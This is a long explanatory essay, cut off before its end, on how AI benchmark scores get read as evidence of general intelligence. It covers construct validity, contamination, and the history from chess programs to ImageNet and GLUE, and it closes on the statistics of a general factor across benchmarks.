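# How AI benchmarks become proxies for general intelligence, and why they multiply

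## What is a benchmark, and what can a score on it show?

An AI benchmark is a set of test items with a scoring rule, which a research community shares to compare systems. The items might be exam questions, photographs to label or software bugs to fix. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and researchers use them to judge whether a new method works. Governments have begun to use benchmarks too. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) notes that the European Union's AI Act names them among the indicators for deciding which models pose a systemic risk. Many people also take a high score as a sign of general intelligence, but whether a score supports that conclusion depends on what it measures.

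*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) defines the basic terms. A benchmark combines one or more datasets with a metric, and its makers and users take it to represent some task or set of abilities. Others must also adopt it, so that there are results to compare. The task is the kind of problem the dataset specifies. The metric turns successes and failures on single items into one number, usually the percentage correct. The system with the best number is called "state of the art" on that task, which means only that it was at the top of one table on one date. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the best systems score so close together near its ceiling that it no longer separates them.

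Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, introduced GSM8K, a collection of 8,500 grade-school word problems, and set aside about 1,000 of them for testing. In one problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies in a week, 16 people share them equally, and the model has to work out how many each person eats. Four batches of 24 make 96 cookies, and 96 divided by 16 is 6. The model writes out its working in ordinary sentences. In the set-up that *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) describes, a program then picks out the last number in the text and awards a point only if it matches the stored answer.

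Grading only the final answer is easy and leaves no room for dispute, which is why so many benchmarks do it. But it ignores how the model reached that answer. A model that reasons perfectly until it slips in the last division gets the same zero as one that writes nonsense. Cobbe and colleagues also noticed the opposite error, in which solutions reach the right number by flawed reasoning.

### Three claims from one exam

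Take a harder mathematics test as the example from here on. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination, or AIME, is a contest for strong high-school students. It comes as two papers a year with 15 problems each, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so that, as *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, explains, a program can mark it by exact match. Suppose that a model gets 27 of the 30 problems right. That is 90%, and somebody might conclude from it

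- that the model solved these problems;
- that it can do this kind of task;
- that it is generally capable, meaning that it does well across many kinds of task, including ones nobody has tested.

People make all three claims from the same score, but the claims need different amounts of evidence. Salaudeen and colleagues say that the wider the gap between what a test measured and what a claim is about, the stronger the evidence has to be. In their example, solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems is reasonable evidence that a system can answer textbook linear algebra questions, but weak evidence that it reasons like a human expert.

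Even a claim limited to these 30 problems needs checking, because each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points and a model's answers vary between runs. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine small open models 20 times each on three mathematics tests, including the 2024 AIME. Between runs they changed only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in a model's output. The scores had standard deviations of 5 to 15 points and varied most on the two shortest tests. Moving one model to different hardware shifted its AIME score by as much as 8 points. The researchers recommend averaging over at least ten runs. A model that gets 90% has less room to vary than those small models, so its scores are probably more stable, but a single run still doesn't show whether 27 correct answers is typical.

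Contamination, the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data, can also inflate a score. A model that has seen the answers can produce 27 correct numbers without solving the problems. Students sat the two 2025 exam papers in February of that year, so a model whose training data end before then is much less likely to have seen them. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) cites work in which models did markedly worse on newly written problems in the style of GSM8K, an older test, than on GSM8K itself, and gives contamination as the likely cause.

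To say that the model can do this kind of task is to say something about problems that it never got. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, separate the two ideas formally. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions. Generalized accuracy is performance on all the questions that could have gone into the set because they are similar to those that did. The second is harder to pin down, because luck in the choice of questions now counts as well. If the 30 problems are a random draw from all such problems, a share *s* correct on *n* items has a standard error of about √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*). For 27 out of 30 that gives √(0.9 × 0.1/30), or 5.5 points, and so a 95% range that runs from about 79% up to the ceiling. For a rival with 24 right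 the same sum gives roughly 66% to 94%. The first model clearly did better on this exam, and the exam leaves it open which of the two is better at problems like these. (Comparing them question by question might settle it; comparing the two percentages does not.)

That calculation overstates how much the exam can show, because it assumes the problems were drawn at random, and AIME problems are not. Students sit the exam without calculators, so, as Bean and colleagues observe, its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, and success on these problems would not predict success on the same problems with bigger numbers. Microsoft's *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) also finds large swings in model accuracy from one year's exam to the next between 1983 and 2025. Evidence for the claim about the task would therefore include results on other years' papers, fresh problems, and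 the same problems reworded or with the numbers changed.

It would also have to specify which kind of task is meant, and people are often vague about this. "Mathematics" is a much broader category than "contest problems with a whole-number answer", and a final-answer exam covers only a small part of it. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), from the team that runs the MathArena evaluation site, reports how models performed on a wider range of mathematics as of May 2026. The best models had saturated the easier final-answer contests. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, where contestants write full proofs, and 74% on questions drawn from recent research papers, so the skill did extend well beyond number-answer problems. But the team also found that models often claimed to prove false statements. No AIME score could have revealed this, because every AIME problem has a correct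 answer to find.

The claim about general capability covers tasks without numerical answers, such as writing essays, planning trips and following instructions, so the evidence for it has to come from tasks unlike the exam. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows how badly the exam can mislead on its own. The researchers trained copies of one base model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on mathematics problems alone. One copy was trained to imitate a stronger model's worked solutions (supervised fine-tuning). Another learned by trial and error, with a reward whenever its final answer was correct (reinforcement learning). On the 2024 AIME, the base model scored 13.0%, the fine-tuned copy 52.0% and the reinforcement-learning copy 55.7%, so the two trained copies were only about one problem apart. The researchers also tested the models on four benchmarks that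 call for little reasoning, with tasks such as holding a conversation about a passage or following formatting instructions. The base model averaged 45.7% on these, while the reinforcement-learning copy averaged 53.2% and the fine-tuned copy 21.1%.

These models were fairly small, and some of the imitator's collapse may be a failure to answer in the expected form, since its scores of around 2% on two of the four tests are hard to explain as lost knowledge. Even so, two models with nearly the same exam score performed very differently outside the exam. Huan and colleagues also checked 20-odd published models, most of which had failed to carry their gains in mathematics over to other domains. Better mathematics therefore came with wider ability in some models and at its expense in others, and the mathematics score alone did not show which had happened. Raji and colleagues go further and argue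 that no fixed dataset could measure general capability at all.

### Construct validity

When a good exam score accompanies poor ability elsewhere, the exam lacks what psychologists call construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the concept it is said to measure. Bean, Hafner and colleagues, in *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, explain this with LinkedIn's puzzle games, which tell players that they are smarter than 95% of chief executives. The games may well time people accurately at puzzles such as sudoku, but those times are a poor guide to who is smarter.

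Nobody can measure intelligence or mathematical reasoning directly, so researchers use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for one they cannot measure. In GSM8K, the concept is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering grade-school word problems, the metric is exact match, and the proxy is the percentage correct. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school mathematics questions, but they are more doubtful where its makers move from "math problems" to "logical reasoning". The validity of a score therefore depends on the claim it is used to support, and the same 90% can be a valid measure of one thing and a bad measure of another.

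One way to check what a test measures is to see whether it agrees with other tests of the same concept and agrees less with tests of different concepts. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) did this for 56 benchmarks in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ranking 53 models on each. Ideally, they would have compared each benchmark with a validated one, but few if any AI benchmarks have been validated, so they compared every benchmark with every other. The accuracy score on BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, failed the check. Its model rankings were closer to those on reasoning benchmarks than to those on other bias benchmarks, so a model may do well on it largely by reasoning well. This matters because BBQ accuracy is often the only bias score that companies report for a new model.

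*Measuring what Matters* is the fullest review so far of how often benchmark makers attend to these issues. Bean and colleagues began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing, most of them from 2020 to 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model then screened the abstracts and kept 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers read the remaining papers and kept 445, each of which introduced or substantially changed a benchmark for language models. The reviewers recorded how each paper defined its concept, chose its items, scored the answers and defended its claims.

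Of the papers reviewed, 78.2% defined the concept they set out to measure. But 47.8% of those definitions were contested, because the concept has several competing definitions or no clear one, so only about four papers in ten offered a definition that most researchers would accept. The reviewers recorded how each paper chose its items, but did not count how many papers defended the choice. In 12.3% of papers, all the items came from whatever datasets were easiest to get, and in another 27.0% some of them did. Only 17.1% used any random sampling, which the error calculation for the exam above assumes. Just over half, 53.4%, offered some evidence that their benchmark measured what they said it did. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so in the other 84% a reader cannot tell from the paper whether the winner won by luck.

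The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. Two reviewers independently read 46 of the papers, and their agreement was moderate (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without going through a conference, and everything after 2024. Still, the 16% figure would have to be far off for the true figure to be reassuring.

### Two senses of "general intelligence"

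"General intelligence" is the construct that causes the most trouble, partly because people use the phrase for two different things.

One sense of "generality" is breadth. Raji and colleagues say researchers use the word for systems that show competence across a wide range of tasks and settings. Breadth is a property of a single system, so in principle one could establish it by testing that system alone on a long and varied list of tasks. Definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system about as capable as people across most cognitive tasks, usually refer to breadth.

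The other is the finding that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do better than average on others, even when the tests look unrelated. Psychologists summarize this pattern with a single statistical dimension, the general factor. The pattern describes a population, because a correlation between tests can only be calculated from the scores of multiple people.

Strong correlations between benchmark scores across a group of models don't show that any of the models has broad ability. Suppose ten models are all poor at everything, but the least poor at algebra is also the least poor at translation, and the rest rank in the same order on every task. Their scores correlate strongly, though none of them has any breadth. A model can also have broad ability when the correlations are weak. If one model is excellent at everything and the others are narrow specialists, the correlations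 across the whole group may be close to zero.

People mix up the two senses whenever they read a model's exam result as they would a student's. A sixteen-year-old who solves 14 of the 15 problems on one AIME paper is very probably good at a lot of other things, and we can guess this because we have long experience of how abilities go together in people. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that this experience does not justify the same guess about a language model. Psychologists try out a test's items on a sample from a defined human population, estimate how strongly each item reflects the trait, and revise the test before they interpret anyone's score. To use the test on a new group, they need measurement invariance, which means that test-takers with the same level of the trait have the same chances of each score, whichever group they come from. A language model is a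 new group, so until someone has checked for invariance, its score may not mean what the same score means for a person.

The same test score can show different things about a person and a program. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) notes that AI developers have been able to beat human intelligence tests since the ANALOGY program of the 1960s, because they could see the kind of question in advance, work out the general solution themselves and code it. A person with ANALOGY's score would probably have been good at much else, but the program could only solve analogies.

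## How did tests built for one purpose come to stand for general intelligence?

Chess had raised the same problem before ANALOGY did. In the 1950s, the founders of AI took up chess as a measure of machine intelligence. They reasoned, in a way most people would have accepted, that clever people tend to play chess well, so a machine that plays it well ought to share whatever makes those people clever. Later researchers built tests out of photographs and English sentences, and again many people took a score on one kind of task as evidence of much wider ability.

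### Chess

The mathematician Claude Shannon wrote the first article on chess programming, *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950). He acknowledged that the problem was perhaps of no practical importance, but he liked chess because its rules and goal are exact and because it is neither trivial nor hopelessly hard. People generally believe that chess requires thinking, so he expected a good chess machine to force them either to admit that machines can think or to narrow what they mean by thinking.

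Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon went further in 1958, writing that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem "to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (2011), by the historian Nathan Ensmenger, quotes the line. In a speech that he and Newell published the same year, Simon forecast that machines would soon handle the whole range of problems to which people had applied their minds, as Roitblat (2025) recounts in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*. The three men's claim about chess, however, required the program to find good moves for the right reasons, because they meant it to simulate human thought.

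Much of Ensmenger's history is about how researchers forgot that condition. Most chess programs came to rely on minimax, a procedure Shannon had described. The program lists its possible moves, the opponent's replies to each, its own replies to those, and so on to a fixed depth. It scores the position at the end of each line, for instance by counting the pieces left (1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook, 9 for a queen). Then it works backwards, assuming each side will pick its best move. Suppose one move allows replies leading to scores of +5 and −3, and another allows replies leading to +1 and 0. The opponent would choose −3 in the first case and 0 in the second, so the program plays the second move.

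Only the scoring step requires much knowledge of chess. The rest is mechanical, so the programs improved whenever faster computers let them look further ahead. Shannon had expected this method to play slowly and badly, and he preferred one that would follow only the promising lines, as strong players do. But researchers almost completely dropped his preferred method after Chess 4.0, a minimax program, won the Association for Computing Machinery's championship in the early 1970s.

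On 11 May 1997, IBM's Deep Blue, which could evaluate 200 million positions a second, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a six-game match. Peterson (1997) reported in *Silicon Champions of the Game* that it was the first time a computer had won a match against a reigning champion. Kasparov had beaten earlier versions of the machine in 1989 and 1996. Schaeffer and Plaat recall in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* that he won easily in 1989.

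People then took Shannon's second option and decided that chess required less thinking than they had supposed. By Roitblat's account, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had argued in 1979 that winning at chess would require general intelligence. By 1996, a year before Kasparov's defeat, Hofstadter was already saying that he used to think chess required thought and now realized that it didn't. The papers from AAAI's 1997 workshop on the match, *Deep Blue Versus Kasparov*, include one whose title asks whether Deep Blue used AI and another called "Chess Isn't Tough Enough".

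Some of this was moving the goalposts, but not all of it. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (1997) agreed that the machine was unintelligent but thought most commentators gave a bad reason, that it only searched blindly through millions of moves. He replied that any working mechanism, including a grandmaster's neurons, will look blind once somebody can inspect its parts. He called Deep Blue unintelligent because it was so narrow. It couldn't recognize a chess piece, pick one up or discuss the game it had just won.

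McDermott's reason is the better one, although the method also helps explain the narrowness. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", explained how in *AI as Sport* (1997), a book review published a month after the match. A chess program can examine every move because a position offers only about 40. A position in Go can offer 361, and the Go programs of the time were weak. Human players need far less computing because they ignore most moves, reject a move that resembles one that has already failed, and think about parts of the board separately. Programmers had abandoned the first two methods and had never found a good way to program the third. McCarthy wrote that on a board 8 squares by 32, people would play almost as well as before, but existing kinds of program could not search deeply.

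So the score no longer measured what Newell, Shaw and Simon cared about. Newell's *Intellectual Issues in the History of AI* (1983) separates the tasks that AI systems perform from the functions that an intelligent system needs, such as recognizing things and acquiring knowledge. The hope in 1958 was that nobody could build a program to perform the task without building those functions, but minimax let programmers succeed at the task without them. A smartphone app can now be stronger than Deep Blue, as Kasparov has pointed out, and nobody thinks the app is clever at anything else.

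### Shared data and a neutral scorer

Researchers in speech recognition and machine translation built their tests for a much narrower purpose. The engineer John Pierce had complained that glamorous theories had deceived a field that should have been looking at performance. From the mid-1980s, Fred Jelinek at IBM and Charles Wayne at DARPA, the US military's research agency, promoted a way of working that addressed this complaint and became known as the common task framework. Raji and colleagues treat it as the precursor of modern AI benchmarks.

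Enrolled competitors all work from the same public training data, in which each example comes with its correct label. They try to find a rule that predicts the labels, then submit it to a neutral scorer, who tests it on examples the competitors have not seen.

This made research faster and easier to check. Speech and translation groups that used to get new results twice a year could now evaluate an experiment every hour. Breakthroughs remained rare, but everyone could see the small improvements add up. Other fields copied the idea. Before FERET, a face-recognition programme the US government started in 1993, only a few developers had reported results on a common set of images, so nobody could properly compare the algorithms.

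The original tasks were practical, such as transcribing speech. A test was valid if it resembled the job, and a high score meant that a system would probably do that job better than its rivals. Raji and colleagues argue that later benchmark makers kept the shared data, competition and scoring, but applied them to aims such as "visual understanding" that don't correspond to any particular job.

### ImageNet

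In 2009, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues presented ImageNet, a collection of photographs labelled with the objects in them, for training and testing programs that recognize objects. It had about 20 times as many categories and 100 times as many images as the most popular collections then. Researchers competed on it every year from 2010 to 2017.

ImageNet's makers made broad claims for it, but only about vision. In 2009 they described its coverage of "the image world" as the most comprehensive and diverse available. Li later called the project an attempt to map the entire world of objects, and called large-scale object recognition the "north star" of computer vision. Others extended the claims to general intelligence. Raji and colleagues say that people often cite rising ImageNet scores as a sign of progress towards general-purpose AI, and give the example of Ilya Sutskever,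 a co-founder of OpenAI, doing so in 2018.

By 2015 the best programs were making fewer errors on the contest's photographs than a trained human labeller. The winning programs could only sort pictures into a fixed list of categories, so their wins were no better evidence of general intelligence than Deep Blue's. But their methods were more widely useful than minimax, which had little use outside games like chess. Raji and colleagues accept that the current deep learning movement, which trains large neural networks on large amounts of data, would not have been possible without ImageNet. Anyone who took the rising scores to mean that the field had found a widely useful technique was therefore right, and could believe this without thinking that any of the winning systems was generally capable.

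### GLUE

GLUE, which appeared in 2018, already had the wider claim in its name, General Language Understanding Evaluation. Most language programs at the time handled a single task, and GLUE was designed to encourage ones that could apply what they had learned about a language to several. It combined nine English-language tasks and ranked systems on a public leaderboard. Each task asks for a judgement about one sentence or a pair of sentences, such as whether two sentences mean the same thing or one follows from the other.

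This does test a kind of generality, because a model that uses what it learned on one task to do better at another has generalized. Raji and colleagues concede that a benchmark of this sort can in principle test for that, but they object to concluding that a model that does well on these tasks understands language. GLUE's tasks leave out many important aspects of understanding, including most of what people do in conversation.

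Researchers first demonstrated the success of BERT, a Google language model, on GLUE, which helped make the model's reputation. In 2019 models overtook GLUE's human baseline, and its makers released a harder set of tasks, SuperGLUE. In January 2021 Microsoft announced that its model DeBERTa had surpassed human performance on SuperGLUE too, and called this "an important milestone toward general AI". The benchmarks' makers had described both as tools for research towards general-purpose language technology. Microsoft was using the result to promote a model, and its claim was no longer limited to language.

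### Why do people take more from a score than it shows?

The inference from people is the best-documented cause, at least for chess. Ensmenger shows that the computer industry relied on it when hiring. Advertisements for programmers in the 1950s and 1960s emphasized skill at chess and music, and a 1965 article advised recruiters to look for "the chess player, the solver of mathematical puzzles". Many early programmers therefore played chess themselves, and assumed that people who were good at it were good at thinking. The Computer History Museum offers a deeper explanation, that AI's founders had inherited from Western philosophy the idea that logic separates people from animals. This may be right, but it is an interpretation and is harder to check than the evidence from hiring.

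The evidence is thinner for ImageNet and GLUE. Raji and colleagues observe that the makers of such benchmarks are often inspired by the breadth of human abilities, and the GLUE paper contrasts single-task programs with the way people understand language. This doesn't prove that readers of the scores were reasoning from human abilities when they thought of general AI, though they probably were.

Passing a test does not establish general intelligence because, as ANALOGY showed, a program can pass by a method that works on nothing else. Roitblat calls it a logical fallacy to infer a program's method from its success.

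A test result can be good evidence of broad ability without proving it. The strength of the evidence depends on how often test-takers without broad ability would pass. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of people with broad ability pass an exam and only 10% of other people do. A pass then multiplies the odds that the test-taker has broad ability by nine. If developers can build narrow programs that pass 80% of the time, a pass by a program multiplies those odds by only 90/80, or about 1.1. Skill at chess was good evidence of broad ability in people because almost nobody can search millions of positions. It became poor evidence of broad ability in computers once they could.

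Modern language models are harder to test than chess programs because they have no single job. A company can test a speech recognizer on the kind of speech it will have to transcribe, but there is no such standard for a model that answers any request. People can combine tasks however they like. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) gives the example of solving a mathematics equation through poetry in Latin. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of ways requests can differ. If requests vary in ten respects, with five possibilities for each, there are nearly ten million kinds of request. With twelve respects, there are about 244 million. Nobody can test them all, so the requests that people do test have to stand for the rest.

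The arithmetic is sound, but the idea that this makes people read too much into scores is a conjecture. It can't be the whole explanation, because people also read too much into chess results when the programs could only play chess. More plausibly, it has made an existing tendency to overinterpret results harder to avoid.

Researchers also like a single number that everyone can compare. By the 1960s chess had the Elo system, which rates tournament players on a common scale, so researchers could enter a program in tournaments and track its progress by its rating. Those working on natural language or deductive reasoning had nothing equivalent, and Ensmenger thinks this is partly why chess became AI's leading experimental subject. An article in the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's even suggested computer chess as a general measure of how far AI still was from its goals.

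Researchers clearly found such numbers attractive. Nobody in this literature has tested whether a number makes a result seem more general than it is, but it plausibly could, because percentages on different tests look alike. The computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, whom Raji and colleagues quote, pointed out in 2012 that 80% accuracy may be enough for telling irises apart, while somebody sorting edible mushrooms from poisonous ones might want 99% or more. The average of the two accuracies has no clear meaning. A chess rating can mislead in a similar way, because it puts a program on the same scale as people, and a reader may forget that the scale covers only chess.

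Publicity is the remaining cause, and developers, the press and funders have all contributed to it. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 110 critical studies, describes benchmarks as central to how companies release and market their models. It cites an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Baidu, the Chinese search company, cheated on ImageNet, and Raji and colleagues say it did so to inflate its claims about its products. *Newsweek* decided what Kasparov's match was about before it ended, putting "The Brain's Last Stand" on the cover of an issue dated 5 May 1997, six days before he lost.

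AI researchers have also treated narrow results as evidence about general intelligence when it suited them. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus mocked the chess programs of the day, one of which had lost to a ten-year-old. AI researchers arranged for him to play a newer program, MacHack, which beat him. A bulletin for AI researchers ran a triumphant headline, and the field used the result for years to deflect his criticism. Dreyfus had never claimed to be good at chess, and his defeat had no bearing on his argument about the limits of AI.

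The evidence about funders is mixed. In the 1970s the Lighthill report, a highly critical British review, led to cuts in AI funding around the world, and tournaments gave researchers some visible progress to point to. From 1980 the Fredkin Prize offered $100,000 for the first program to beat a reigning world champion. But not every funder wanted to pay for chess. McCarthy recalled explaining to a DARPA manager how a student's chess program helped with recognizing complex patterns in general. The manager accepted this but asked that the student not acknowledge DARPA's support. McCarthy suspected that big companies found chess easier to justify as publicity than as research. McCarthy (1989), a draft written eight years before Deep Blue won, had already complained that chess programming had become like a sport and a business.

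### Can a finite dataset represent general ability?

Raji and colleagues think the wider reading would be a mistake even without publicity. Their paper takes its title from a 1974 *Sesame Street* book in which the Muppet Grover visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the whole wide world. Its rooms include one for things you find on a wall, one for carrots and a "Tall Hall". After seeing them all, Grover opens a door marked "Everything Else" and finds himself outdoors.

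They argue that a dataset is like such a museum because it holds a finite number of items, which particular people chose at a particular time. General vision or language ability has no such limits, so no dataset can represent it, however large, just as adding rooms would not make the museum hold everything. They discuss only "general" ability within one field, such as vision or language, and set AGI aside. If their argument works there, it works at least as well for AGI, which is broader.

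Two more specific charges support the argument. The first is that benchmark makers choose their tasks arbitrarily. A test of general ability should draw its tasks from a theory of that ability, or at least pick them systematically. ImageNet's makers took their categories from WordNet, a database of English words that other researchers had built for another purpose, and these categories range from individual dog breeds to "New Zealand beach". GLUE's makers asked colleagues informally for ideas, got 30 proposals, and rejected those with licensing problems, complicated formats or too little room for improvement. The remaining tasks include nothing on pragmatics, the study of how context affects what a speaker means, and do not properly cover negation.

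The other criticism is that a score loses its context. Researchers who located the images in the 2011 version of ImageNet by country found that 45% came from the United States, about 1% from China and 1.2% from India. Others found that searching for pictures in Hindi would have produced a very different dataset, with different-looking weddings and spices. Objects in ImageNet also tend to be in the middle of the frame, unlike objects seen in ordinary life. A paper that reports 90% on "object recognition" leaves all of this out, and readers can't infer it from the score.

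The obvious reply is that a sample can be informative without containing everything. A poll of 1,000 randomly chosen adults estimates support for a policy to within about 3 percentage points, whether the country has five million adults or 200 million. The museum comparison leaves this out. No building could hold the whole world, but a thousand objects drawn at random from the world would teach a visitor a lot about what it contains.

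Burden makes the related point that scientists use many abstract concepts they can't observe directly, such as gravity, and that one reason to keep such a concept is that it helps them predict things. University entrance exams cover very little of what students will do at university, but universities use them because they expect the results to predict how students will fare. By that standard, to find out whether a benchmark can stand for a wider ability, researchers have to test whether its scores predict performance on tasks it leaves out. Raji and colleagues say that these benchmarks "cannot possibly" represent what people claim they do, but the fact that a benchmark has a finite number of tasks isn't enough to justify so strong a conclusion.

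But that reply works only if the tasks were drawn at random from a known population or the test has a record of successful prediction. Pollsters can draw from lists of voters or telephone numbers, but no one has a list of all the tasks that involve language, and GLUE's makers chose theirs partly by how the data was licensed. The charge of arbitrary selection therefore still stands, and it matters more to the argument than the fact that a benchmark is finite. The missing context is also a sampling fault, like interviewing people in one city and reporting the result for the whole country. Researchers could largely correct it for a population they can define, such as photographs people around the world take with their phones, but it is much less clear how they would correct it for "vision".

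Even a perfect random sample would mostly support claims about averages. A model that gets all 1,000 randomly drawn items right could still have a true failure rate as high as 0.3% (the usual 95% limit is about 3 divided by the number of items), or 3,000 failures in a million uses. Those failures might all occur on one kind of request. Burden imagines a chess machine that beats the world champion and loses to an amateur, and asks whether it is good at chess. Its average might look fine even though its losses to amateurs would matter to its owner.

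Defenders of benchmarks can also say that the makers often claim less than their readers do. Raji and colleagues partly agree, writing that hype and community habits have inflated the meaning of a good score even where a benchmark's creators never mentioned general intelligence. The cases above mostly support this. Shannon doubted that chess had any practical importance, ImageNet's makers talked about vision, and Microsoft, rather than its makers, linked a language test to general AI. Newell, Shaw and Simon are the exception. They said that chess went to the core of the human intellect, though they were thinking of a program that worked as people do.

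That clears some of the makers, but it doesn't make the wider reading any more accurate. Nor are the makers entirely innocent, since anyone who puts "General Language Understanding" in a title can expect some readers to believe it. (These are also famous cases, which critics picked because the overreading was so plain. They show that it happens and leave open how often.)

Raji and colleagues would reserve benchmarks for concrete, well-defined tasks. To study broader abilities, they recommend other methods, such as deliberately trying to make a system fail and closely analyzing its errors. A hospital can easily follow this advice for software that transcribes doctors' notes, but it is harder to follow for a model that staff will use for whatever tasks arise, because someone still has to decide which failures to look for.

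## Do scores on different benchmarks rise together, and does that show one general ability?

The easiest way to check whether a benchmark's scores predict performance on other tasks is to compare the same models' scores on several benchmarks. Researchers have done this many times and usually find that models near the top on one benchmark are near the top on the others, even when the benchmarks look unrelated. This pattern is the strongest argument for treating a narrow test as a proxy for something more general.

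Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, publishes one such comparison. It ranks models on each benchmark and measures how well every pair of rankings agrees. The measure is a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. Across 17 benchmarks (its notes on method say 15) the median is 0.73. Epoch AI also sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median was 0.79 for two benchmarks from the same category and 0.68 for two from different categories. (The notes on method swap these two figures, apparently by mistake.)

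Suppose one of two randomly chosen models beats the other on one benchmark. If scores roughly follow a bell curve, a rank correlation of 0.68 means that the same model will also win on the other benchmark about 75% of the time, and 0.79 means about 80%. So a mathematics benchmark is almost as useful as another coding benchmark for guessing which of two models is better at coding.

That holds for two models picked at random, but people rarely choose between models that way. Epoch AI points out that some of its benchmarks cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Models that far apart will rank the same way on almost any benchmark. Someone choosing between two models released in the same spring should expect benchmarks to disagree more often. Some pairs of benchmarks also had as few as five models in common.

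### Principal component analysis

Seventeen benchmarks have 136 pairwise correlations, so researchers usually summarize them with principal component analysis. They first rescale each benchmark so that its scores have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 (variance is the average squared distance from the mean). With *k* benchmarks, the total variance is then *k*. Next they find the weighted sum of the benchmark scores that varies most from model to model. They require the squared weights to add up to 1, because otherwise doubling the weights would increase the variance. This sum is the first principal component. Each later component is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with all the earlier components.

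In the simplest case, every pair of benchmarks has the same correlation, *r*. No benchmark is special, so the best weights are equal, and each has to be 1/√*k* for the squares to add up to 1. The variance of the sum then has two parts. The benchmarks' own variances contribute 1/*k* each, and there are *k* of them, which makes 1. The correlations contribute *r*/*k* for each of the *k*(*k* − 1) ordered pairs, which makes (*k* − 1)*r*. The first component therefore holds this share of the total variance:

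(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k*

If ten benchmarks all correlate with one another at 0.73, the first principal component explains (1 + 9 × 0.73)/10, or 76%, of the variance in their standardized scores. The other nine components explain less than 3% each. If the benchmarks were uncorrelated, every component would explain 10%.

When the weights in the first component are all positive and of similar size, the component is close to a plain average of the scores, and people call it a general factor. The 76% of the variance it explains follows directly from ten benchmarks correlating at 0.73, so that figure summarizes the correlations and can't be extra evidence about what causes them.

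Even random scores produce a first component somewhat larger than the others, so researchers need a way to tell which components are real. Most use parallel analysis. They generate many tables of random numbers with the same number of models and benchmarks, and keep a component only if it is larger than its counterpart in 95% of the random tables. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) kept only the first component. It had as much variance as 9.53 single benchmarks, far above its cutoff of 1.79, while the second had 0.91, below its cutoff of 1.57.

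### Evidence for a general factor

Charles Spearman first described the general factor in people in 1904. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, writes that the first component of a set of human tests typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variance.

The first studies of language models are dated, because they tested models far weaker than today's. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models of GPT-3's generation on 27 tasks from HELM, a broad collection of language-model tests. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. The researchers concluded that these models had three separate abilities rather than one. Comprehension accounted for 33% of the variance, plain text prediction for 31% and reasoning for 17%. Together they accounted for 82%, which differs from the sum of these figures because of rounding.

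Two findings support the three factors. A second statistical method found nearly the same ones, and models with instruction tuning, which is extra training in following users' requests, tended to be better at reasoning and worse at text prediction. But the statistical fit was poor, as the researchers expected with so few models, and the factors were correlated. Comprehension correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with text prediction. An average correlation of 0.56 across 27 tasks also guarantees that the first principal component accounts for at least 58% of the variance. Burnell and colleagues chose the set of factors that best balanced fit and simplicity, then rotated them, which means choosing new axes so that each task belongs mainly to one factor. Rotation spreads out variance that a principal component analysis would have put in one component. Their data are compatible with three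 abilities and also with a large general dimension that has smaller ones beneath it.

The next two studies used more models and emphasized the general dimension. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, had 591 models and 12 benchmarks. Krakauer reports that their general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance. They preferred to call what it measured "achievement" instead of intelligence. They thought it resembled people's accumulated knowledge, and they found little evidence of an ability to solve unfamiliar problems. (Chollet's distinction between skill and intelligence is similar.)

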